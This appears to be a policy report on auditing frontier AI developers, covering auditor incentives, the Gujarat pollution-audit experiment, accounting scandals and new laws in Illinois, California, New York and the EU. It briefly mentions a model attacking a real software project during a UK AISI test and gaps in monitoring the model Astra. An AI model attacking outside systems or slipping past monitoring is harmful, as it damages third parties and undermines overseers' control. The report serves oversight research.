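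Comparing fingerprints is the most direct way to check that customers get the system the auditor tested. The auditor records the fingerprint of the weights, filters and settings it tested, and the servers that customers use later attest to theirs. An enclave used only for the audit cannot provide this check, because it proves only what ran during the test. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to confirm the match at AAL-2 and above.

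Without attestation, an auditor can send the same prompts to the audited copy and the public product. The auditor uses ordinary customer accounts for the public product, so the company cannot tell which accounts belong to the audit. Suppose the two versions give different answers to 1% of typical prompts, and each version always answers the same prompt in the same way. With 300 random prompts, the auditor has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the versions differ on only one prompt in a million, the chance falls to 0.03%. The method catches a swapped model or a missing filter, but probably not a change that only rare prompts trigger. West Virginia's method has the same strength and limit because it also measures ordinary use.

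### Auditing without permission

Outsiders who test a public product without the company's permission also see what ordinary customers get, and the company has no say in what they publish. But they take risks that a hired auditor does not. A researcher who looks for harmful answers may break the terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards. In late 2023, the image generator Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that it could reproduce frames from films.

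A researcher may also fear a lawsuit or prosecution. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer "without authorization". A group of academics wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers to test hiring websites for discrimination, and they challenged the Act in court. In 2020, a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms of service would not by itself be a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act the following year but left open whether a company's terms can determine what counts as authorised.

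In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies make two commitments to people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue these people for their research. Under a technical one, companies would promise not to suspend their accounts for it. One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Under the proposal, independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants, so that companies don't choose their own critics.

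Companies have mostly granted narrower protection, either for conventional security research or for people they admit to a programme, such as the hackers Anthropic pays to attack its classifiers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives vetted security researchers more permissive models, but Hurel and colleagues note that it does not cover other kinds of testing. Their report lists safe-harbour clauses among its controls, but only for evaluators who already have an agreement with the developer.

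Governments have been cautious too. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't clearly cover tests for bias. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for researchers who bypass technical protections to study bias and other harmful outputs in AI systems. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines, but not from developers whose models run on neither.

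## Who pays the auditors, and who checks them?

The six companies that have pledged to use external auditors by the end of 2026 can choose their own, and will presumably pay them. Most audit markets work this way. The arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

### The price of an honest report

Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer broke its own safety rules. If the auditor reports this, the developer will hire a different auditor, and the first will lose $10 million in future fees. If the auditor instead reports that the developer followed its rules, there is a one-in-ten chance that it will be caught and pay a penalty.

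Let *F* be the fees an honest report would cost, *q* the chance that someone catches a false one, and *P* the penalty. A false report costs *qP* on average, so it pays whenever *F* is greater than *qP*. To deter it, the penalty has to satisfy

*P* > *F*/*q* = $10 million / 0.1 = $100 million

Few AI auditors could pay that much. An auditor with $5 million in assets can lose at most $5 million, so even if it were certain to be caught, the penalty would not outweigh $10 million in fees. The auditor might also lose its reputation and other clients, but some clients prefer a lenient auditor.

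If someone else assigns auditors at random, an honest report no longer loses the auditor any business, and *F* falls to zero. The auditor could still keep the fee and skip the work. If a proper audit takes $400,000 of staff time and the chance of detection is still one in ten, the penalty must exceed $4 million to deter this. The developer could also offer a bribe. With a penalty of $5 million, a false report costs the auditor $500,000 on average, so the auditor would profit from accepting any larger bribe. Random assignment therefore makes honesty much easier to enforce, but somebody still has to check the auditors.

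This calculation assumes that auditors know when they are slightly distorting their findings. Max Bazerman and other psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. If so, penalties would do little, because auditors do not weigh the risk of being penalized for a bias they haven't noticed.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of these ideas comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a certified auditor, who measures their pollution on three visits a year and reports to the state regulator. An auditor could lose its certificate for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while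 a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, went on hiring their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

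- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

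Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. Those auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but according to the re-checks, 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more violations at the plants they had been assigned, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. The improvement is also hard to reconcile with the idea that auditors can't help being biased.

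Six months after the last audits, the plants' average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the fall at 28%. This result is less certain than the one on reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty comparison plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

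The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution the most, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

The treated plants got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because reported pollution at the treated plants jumped when it began. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They also warn that, over time, the people doing the re-checks might collude with the auditors.

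Gujarat's pollution regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the draw. The regulator also sets the fee in advance, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a summary by 3ie, which funds studies of development programmes.

### From chimneys to models

The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that the same auditors reported differently depending on who chose and paid them. The re-checks are harder to copy because only some of an AI auditor's work can be repeated. A second team can rerun a test on a model or count the errors in a sample of logs, just as a technician can measure the same chimney twice, but no second measurement can show whether METR was right to agree that a risk is "very low". If bonuses depended on what others can re-check, auditors would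 have a reason to spend their time on tests and neglect judgements like METR's.

Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, but only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model in depth. A new auditor has to spend time learning how the company works. For complex audits of this kind, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

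Hiring tools are a closer match because they have many vendors, and another auditor can repeat a comparison of selection rates using the same data. New York City's law has rules on auditor independence, but it still lets the company being audited choose and pay its auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

The plants cleaned up partly because a regulator read the reports and could cut off their electricity. An honest report on an AI developer will have less effect if nobody has the power to act on it.

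### Enron and the inspection of auditors

In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, and in 2002 the firm stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

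The risk of losing the entire firm, about as large a penalty as an auditor can face, did not prevent Andersen's failures in auditing Enron. One likely reason is that the partners who handled Enron would have borne much of the damage from losing that client, while the penalty for keeping it fell on tens of thousands of colleagues. Brundage and colleagues note that some professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Enron provided well under 2% of Andersen's revenue, so a firm-wide limit would not have caught the problem, though a limit on how much each partner or office depended on one client might have.

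Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This non-profit body registers auditors of listed companies, sets their standards and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board. The Act also restricted consulting for audit clients, required lead audit partners to rotate and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. However, companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt this.

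Inspections seem to improve audits. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries whose governments kept the board's inspectors out. Auditors whom the board could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that refuse inspectors differ from others in many ways, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors had left the market after the Act, and that they tended to be worse than those that stayed.

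Inspectors still find many problems. In 46% of the audits the board reviewed in 2023, its staff expected to conclude that the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. The board looks for risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The accounting firm KPMG cheated by hiring people from the board, obtaining confidential lists of the audits the board was about to inspect, and having staff revise the paperwork. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case. In terms of the calculation, this cheating reduced *q*, the chance of detection. Gujarat's re-checks were unannounced, which guarded against this.

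The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for about a decade, although journalists at the *Financial Times* had questioned them for years. For several years, EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee as evidence of the money, without getting confirmation directly from the bank. AI auditors face the same temptation to skip independent confirmation whenever a developer supplies the logs.

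Germany already had a public body to oversee auditors. In 2023, it fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of major companies for two years. The body's head had lost his job after admitting to trading Wirecard shares in 2020, while his staff were looking into EY's work.

### Remedies proposed for AI

Each remedy in the table changes a different part of the auditor's calculation.

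| Remedy | Effect on the auditor's incentives | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public auditors | They earn no fees that honesty could cost them | Slow hiring, political pressure |
| Pooled fees, with assigned auditors | An honest report costs no future business | Someone needs the power to assign, and there are few auditors to assign |
| Cooling-off periods between jobs at a developer and an auditor | Staff cannot trade leniency for an immediate job offer | Even fewer qualified people |
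| Accreditation | A dishonest auditor can lose the right to work | Credentials may not predict good audits |
| A standards board | Reviewers can see more easily when a report falls short | Rules go out of date, and industry may shape them |
| An oversight body for auditors | Higher chance of detection and a larger penalty | The body may favour the industry it oversees |

A pool would cost developers little. At roughly $1 million per AAL-2 audit, covering all six companies that made the pledge would cost about $6 million. Deciding who should run the pool is harder, because developers who run it together can choose lenient auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators, business customers or insurers could pay instead. Insurers have a good reason to want the truth, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Because there is little evidence on how these arrangements perform,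 they recommend none of them, but they call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

Paying auditors from a common pool would achieve little if companies could still choose their auditors. A plant in Gujarat, for example, would look for a lenient auditor even if it didn't pay the auditor directly.

Cooling-off periods exclude more of the qualified people in AI than in accounting, because many of those who understand frontier models have recently worked for a developer. Brundage and colleagues would let these people do narrow technical work as subcontractors but not lead an audit. A firm could then put its name to an audit carried out by a subcontractor with a conflict of interest. One safeguard is to require the lead auditor to sign the findings personally, which has improved results in financial auditing. Personal signatures also address the problem at Andersen, where the decision-makers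 did not bear the full penalty.

Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors through a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with additional certificates in fields such as biosecurity. People without the qualification could still work on audits in limited roles. California has taken up the simpler idea of a public registry of auditors.

The paper also recommends a body like the US accounting board to set standards for AI auditors, check their work, fine them and revoke their accreditation. It would be a non-profit that can pay more than the civil service, and a government would give final approval to its standards. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, many of whom would come from outside AI and auditing. Its inspectors might give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether both reach the same conclusion. That would be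 the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's re-checks, though two auditors with the same training may make the same mistakes.

Auditors also need some protection from lawsuits, because an AI developer can afford a long one over a damaging report and most auditors cannot. The threat of a suit discourages honest reports, just as the threat of lost fees does, and may lead auditors to decline the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want legal safe harbours to cover auditors as well as researchers, provided they follow accepted practice. The wording matters, because protection that also covered careless reports would reduce the penalty for writing them.

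### Public or private auditors

Private auditors can hire quickly, pay market salaries, work in several countries, and move staff to wherever the demand is. Governments do these things slowly, and because AI changes every few months, an auditor who arrives late may be testing an outdated model.

Public auditors do not depend on developers for repeat business. They can have security clearances and a legal right to enter a developer's premises, so they can handle evidence that the developer would not give to a private firm, such as details of how a model helps with weapons. But a government that wants its own AI companies to win also has a stake in the result.

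Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at how nine high-risk areas divide audit work between public and private bodies, including aircraft certification, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the work where the potential harm was greater, the claims were harder to verify, the information was more sensitive and fewer companies controlled the market. At nuclear plants, for example, public bodies judge the evidence on cybersecurity and check the auditors, but both they and the operators collect the evidence.

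On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public oversight could audit governance and security and run black-box tests. This division makes sense because it puts public auditors where a leak or a false report would do most harm. However, the study records who audits each industry, not how well they do it, so some of these arrangements may have survived through habit.

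Someone has to check the auditor, even when it is a public body like UK AISI. When a model attacked a real software project during a UK AISI test, UK AISI ran the investigation itself. Anthropic published a separate assessment, but the company had its own reputation to protect.

### Too few auditors, and dependent ones

Non-profits and government institutes together probably had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing frontier AI in January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, had 15 to 20. UK AISI had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body auditing advanced AI for a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees, roughly as many as all the non-profits and government institutes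 had together.

Brundage and colleagues think auditors can find enough people for broad coverage at the lower assurance levels by recruiting from universities and large professional firms. They warn that if governments require more audits than auditors can do well, auditors will cut corners. Gujarat's 24,000-rupee audits are an example of such corner-cutting.

Philanthropists and the developers themselves pay for most of this work. An evaluator that takes no money from developers still depends on them for access to their models, which they grant voluntarily. METR, for example, has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. For such an evaluator, *F* in the calculation above would stand for the access it could lose by publishing something embarrassing. A pool of fees would not remove this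 pressure, and neither would random assignment, unless the developer had to give access to whichever auditor it was assigned.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to answer their questions. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for its independent inquiry into the same incident.

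OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

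The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of the model Astra to the press, and said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material outside the company.

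Outsiders cannot settle this from the public record. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential information, and an employee who works with outside auditors handles a lot of it. But OpenAI has not said which rules Korbak broke, so his former colleagues cannot tell what they may safely say to an auditor. The letter says current employees are afraid to speak up, and it raises the concern that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

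The dismissals did not stop METR from publishing its findings about gaps in OpenAI's monitoring later that month, but any effect on how frankly employees talk to the next auditor would be much harder to see. In US financial auditing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes it illegal for a listed company's directors and officers to coerce or mislead its auditor. Developers' contracts with AI evaluators could include a similar ban and protect employees who answer the evaluators' questions.

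## Which laws now require assessments and audits?

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Most other AI laws let companies assess their own systems, or regulate auditors without requiring anyone to use them. The table compares the main laws as of early December 2026. It leaves out older and narrower rules, such as Canada's for federal departments and New York City's for hiring tools.

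| Law | Who must comply | Required check, and who does it | Start | What the public sees | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Yearly audit by an outside party | January 2028 | Summary and redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California, SB 53 | Same revenue threshold | Risk assessment by the developer | January 2026 | Safety framework, summaries of assessments | $1 million per violation |
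| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same revenue threshold | Risk assessment by the developer | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors | Review of auditors' competence and independence by a state agency | 2028 and 2029 | Registry of auditors | Loss of designation or registration |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers of AI for uses such as hiring, and of AI in regulated products | Conformity assessment by the maker or an outside body, depending on the use | December 2027 or August 2028 | Entry in an EU database for most listed uses | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
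| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Makers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations | Risk assessment by the maker, plus outside evaluators under a voluntary code | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

### Illinois

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the bill, CPA Practice Advisor reports in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*

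The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit if a developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, and together with its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a large company cannot avoid the audit by putting its research in a small subsidiary. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells little is exempt from the audit, however capable its model is, though it still has to publish basic information about each model and report serious incidents.

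From January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, protects its models' weights and manages the risks of using models internally, among other topics. It covers only catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Unfair hiring decisions and emotional dependence on chatbots are outside this definition.

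The auditor checks whether the company complied with the section of the Act that contains the framework, including whether it published what it was required to and kept its own promises. The same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Read literally, the Act requires the auditor to judge whether the company's public claims about danger are accurate, which is much harder than checking that it ran a promised test. The compulsory audit does not cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

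The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system. The Act does not require companies to change auditors periodically, or auditors to wait before taking a job with a client.

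The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not specifically mention access to models, their weights or staff. An auditor could argue that "materials" includes a model with its filters off, but a developer could dispute this.

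In the report, the auditor states whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The report also covers the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must explain them as far as it safely can. The Act is unclear about whether state officials see the full text. One clause gives them access on request, but only "with redactions", while another exempts any unredacted report they hold from freedom-of-information requests. If officials receive only the redacted version, they cannot check whether the company has redacted too much.

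The Act requires companies to "retain" an auditor every year from January 2028 but sets no deadline for the auditor's report. The first results may therefore not appear until well after that date.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, those fines equal 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue. For one with $50 billion, they equal 0.002% and 0.006%.

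Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit could save as much as it would pay in fines. But it would risk a larger fine the next year, and customers and investors would probably learn that it had skipped the audit. The attorney general could also fine a company for each duty it breached. Even so, the fines alone would not force a rich company to comply. The Act does not set a penalty for an auditor who writes a careless report.

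The whistleblower rules have a gap that matters after OpenAI's dismissal of METR's technical contact. They protect safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but they do not list outside auditors. An employee who tells the legally required auditor about a broken promise may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general.

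### What can "generally accepted" mean?

The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In US accounting, these standards are written rules for planning an audit, gathering evidence and supervising staff. The only such standard for frontier AI is AEF-1, which covers evaluations, and the Illinois Act does not name anyone to write the others.

Auditors could borrow the standards accountants use to check statements about things other than money, such as a company's greenhouse gas emissions. These standards explain how to collect and weigh evidence on almost any subject. But they also require suitable criteria, precise enough for different auditors to reach similar conclusions, and in Illinois most of the criteria will come from the developer's own framework. If the developer promises to test, before release, whether each new model could help with biological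 weapons, an auditor can look for the tests, but a promise of "appropriate" safeguards gives the auditor nothing to measure the safeguards against.

Accounting history suggests another answer. In 1938, investigators discovered that the US drug company McKesson & Robbins had recorded millions of dollars of inventory that did not exist, and that its auditors had never physically checked it. In 1941, the Securities and Exchange Commission began to require auditors to state that they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards". The profession did not formally adopt written standards until 1948, so for seven years the phrase meant roughly what competent auditors did. In Illinois, the practices of the first few auditors could likewise become the accepted standard.

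The comparison is imperfect because the United States already had a large accounting profession with decades of shared practice in 1941, while AI auditing has a handful of organisations and a few published reviews. If a developer's first auditor is lenient, that leniency could become the accepted standard.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though they can comply by reporting that none did.

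Developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The state legislature amended it in 2026 through bill S.8828, which brought it close to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one "core regulatory template". New York, like Illinois, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and a dedicated office in New York's financial regulator oversees them. The main difference among the three laws is Illinois's audit requirement. Latham & Watkins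 (2026) found nothing like it in California or New York law.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two more California laws, this time covering auditors. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes them as a framework for outside audits.

The first law, SB 813, lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations, outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 2028 to decide how to choose these organisations and when to suspend them. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A designated organisation may charge the companies it assesses market-rate fees, but the fees cannot depend on the result.

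No company has to hire a verification organisation under the California law. The law explicitly does not make an audit a condition of developing or using AI in the state, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, calls the framework voluntary. An earlier draft would have created a commission to set both minimum standards and more demanding ones for advanced safety, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Early drafts also offered companies some protection from liability. Virginia's HB 797 also concerns verification organisations.

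The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that from January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law without registering. The law also says what auditors must do:

- They may not audit their own work, or take part if they have a relationship that would compromise their independence.
- Nobody may work on the audit of a company that employed them in a relevant role during the previous 12 months.
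- The report must list matters the auditor did not assess and material gaps in access.
- Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years.
- They may not punish their own employees for reporting misconduct.

These rules are more detailed than those of Illinois, but the legislature weakened one of them. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor can finish a favourable report and then immediately apply for a job at the company.

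Licensed accountants can meet the law's independence and reporting rules by following their own professional standards, which makes it easier for accounting firms to enter the market. Auditors send their reports to the company they audited, and the law does not require anyone to publish them. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. California will have a system for supervising frontier audits before it requires them, because neither SB 53 nor SB 813 makes frontier developers hire an auditor.

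### A proposal to put auditors inside companies

AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, was introduced on 7 December 2026 and would rewrite SB 53. Two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, are co-sponsoring it, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). California's Department of Justice is also a sponsor.

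The bill would station "embedded evaluators" inside frontier developers and lower the computing threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. It would also count as a catastrophic risk recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the bill as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". He strongly supports it but expects its authors to fix technical problems first.

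An evaluator who works inside a company could question staff while they are still deciding whether to release a model. An annual auditor would often arrive after the decision, and a frontier developer may release several models between audits. Continuous presence is closer to what Brundage and colleagues describe for AAL-3, though working inside a company does not guarantee an evaluator the access or tools that level requires.

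Bank supervision has the same weakness. US regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, where they learn far more than occasional visitors would but also spend every day with the people they supervise. A 2013 review of one of these regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, recommended that it reconsider the practice, partly because resident examiners can lose their objectivity. Rotating examiners regularly would reduce this risk but lose some of their knowledge of the bank.

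### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI, but not always an outside audit. Under Article 43, the maker carries out the assessment alone for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk.

Hiring is one of those uses. So are education, access to benefits and credit, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts. The maker of the interview program would go through these steps:

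1. It checks that its quality management system, the set of procedures it uses for design, testing and data, meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the program meets the rules on matters such as accuracy, logging and human oversight.
3. It confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the program after sale match that documentation.
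4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the program in an EU database.

If the maker later changes the program substantially, it must repeat the assessment. National authorities can demand the documents and test the program, but nobody outside the company has to approve it before sale. A private employer that uses the program also has duties, such as human oversight. The Act also requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, but this applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders and some insurers.

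Outside bodies have a role in two areas, one of which is biometrics, such as recognising faces or inferring emotions. The maker can assess its own biometric system if it has fully applied official European standards covering all the relevant requirements. If those standards do not exist, or the maker followed only part of them, it needs a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to carry out conformity assessments.

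The other area is AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. AI in these products is high-risk under the Act only if both the AI is the product itself or a safety component, and the product's own law requires an outside conformity assessment. The same assessment then covers the AI rules. Software that helps doctors diagnose cancer from scans would normally need an outside check, unlike software that decides who gets a job interview.

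Whether a system needs an outside audit or only a self-assessment depends more on existing product law than on the size of the harm. Self-assessment is weakest where the people affected are least able to complain. For example, a job applicant may never find out that they were wrongly rejected. But auditing hiring tools alone could require more auditors than Europe has.

Amendments in 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the official standards were late.

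Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, and its maker must test it and reduce the risks. The Commission can also evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

A code of practice offers these companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. A company can go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified.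 In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception addresses the shortage of evaluators, but a company that dislikes outside scrutiny has some reason to find every applicant unqualified. Signatories also agree that, after release, they will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model versions and will not retaliate against them for testing the models and publishing the results in good faith.

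Signing is optional, but a company that declines must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Act's fines are far heavier than those in Illinois. For a developer with $50 billion in worldwide turnover, a fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the larger Illinois fine.

### Federal access before release

No US federal statute requires audits of frontier models. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

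That same month, the government showed that it could stop a release without one. US export controls allow the Commerce Department to require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. On 12 June, the department used this power to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, recounts these events and concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

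The argument is that a developer may decline to share a model early but knows that officials can use export controls against the release, so a request works much like a requirement. The opposing view is that the order creates no application process, approval requirement or penalty for refusing, and that two cases in a few weeks do not establish a system. Officials might also have acted against Anthropic's models even without a framework for early access.

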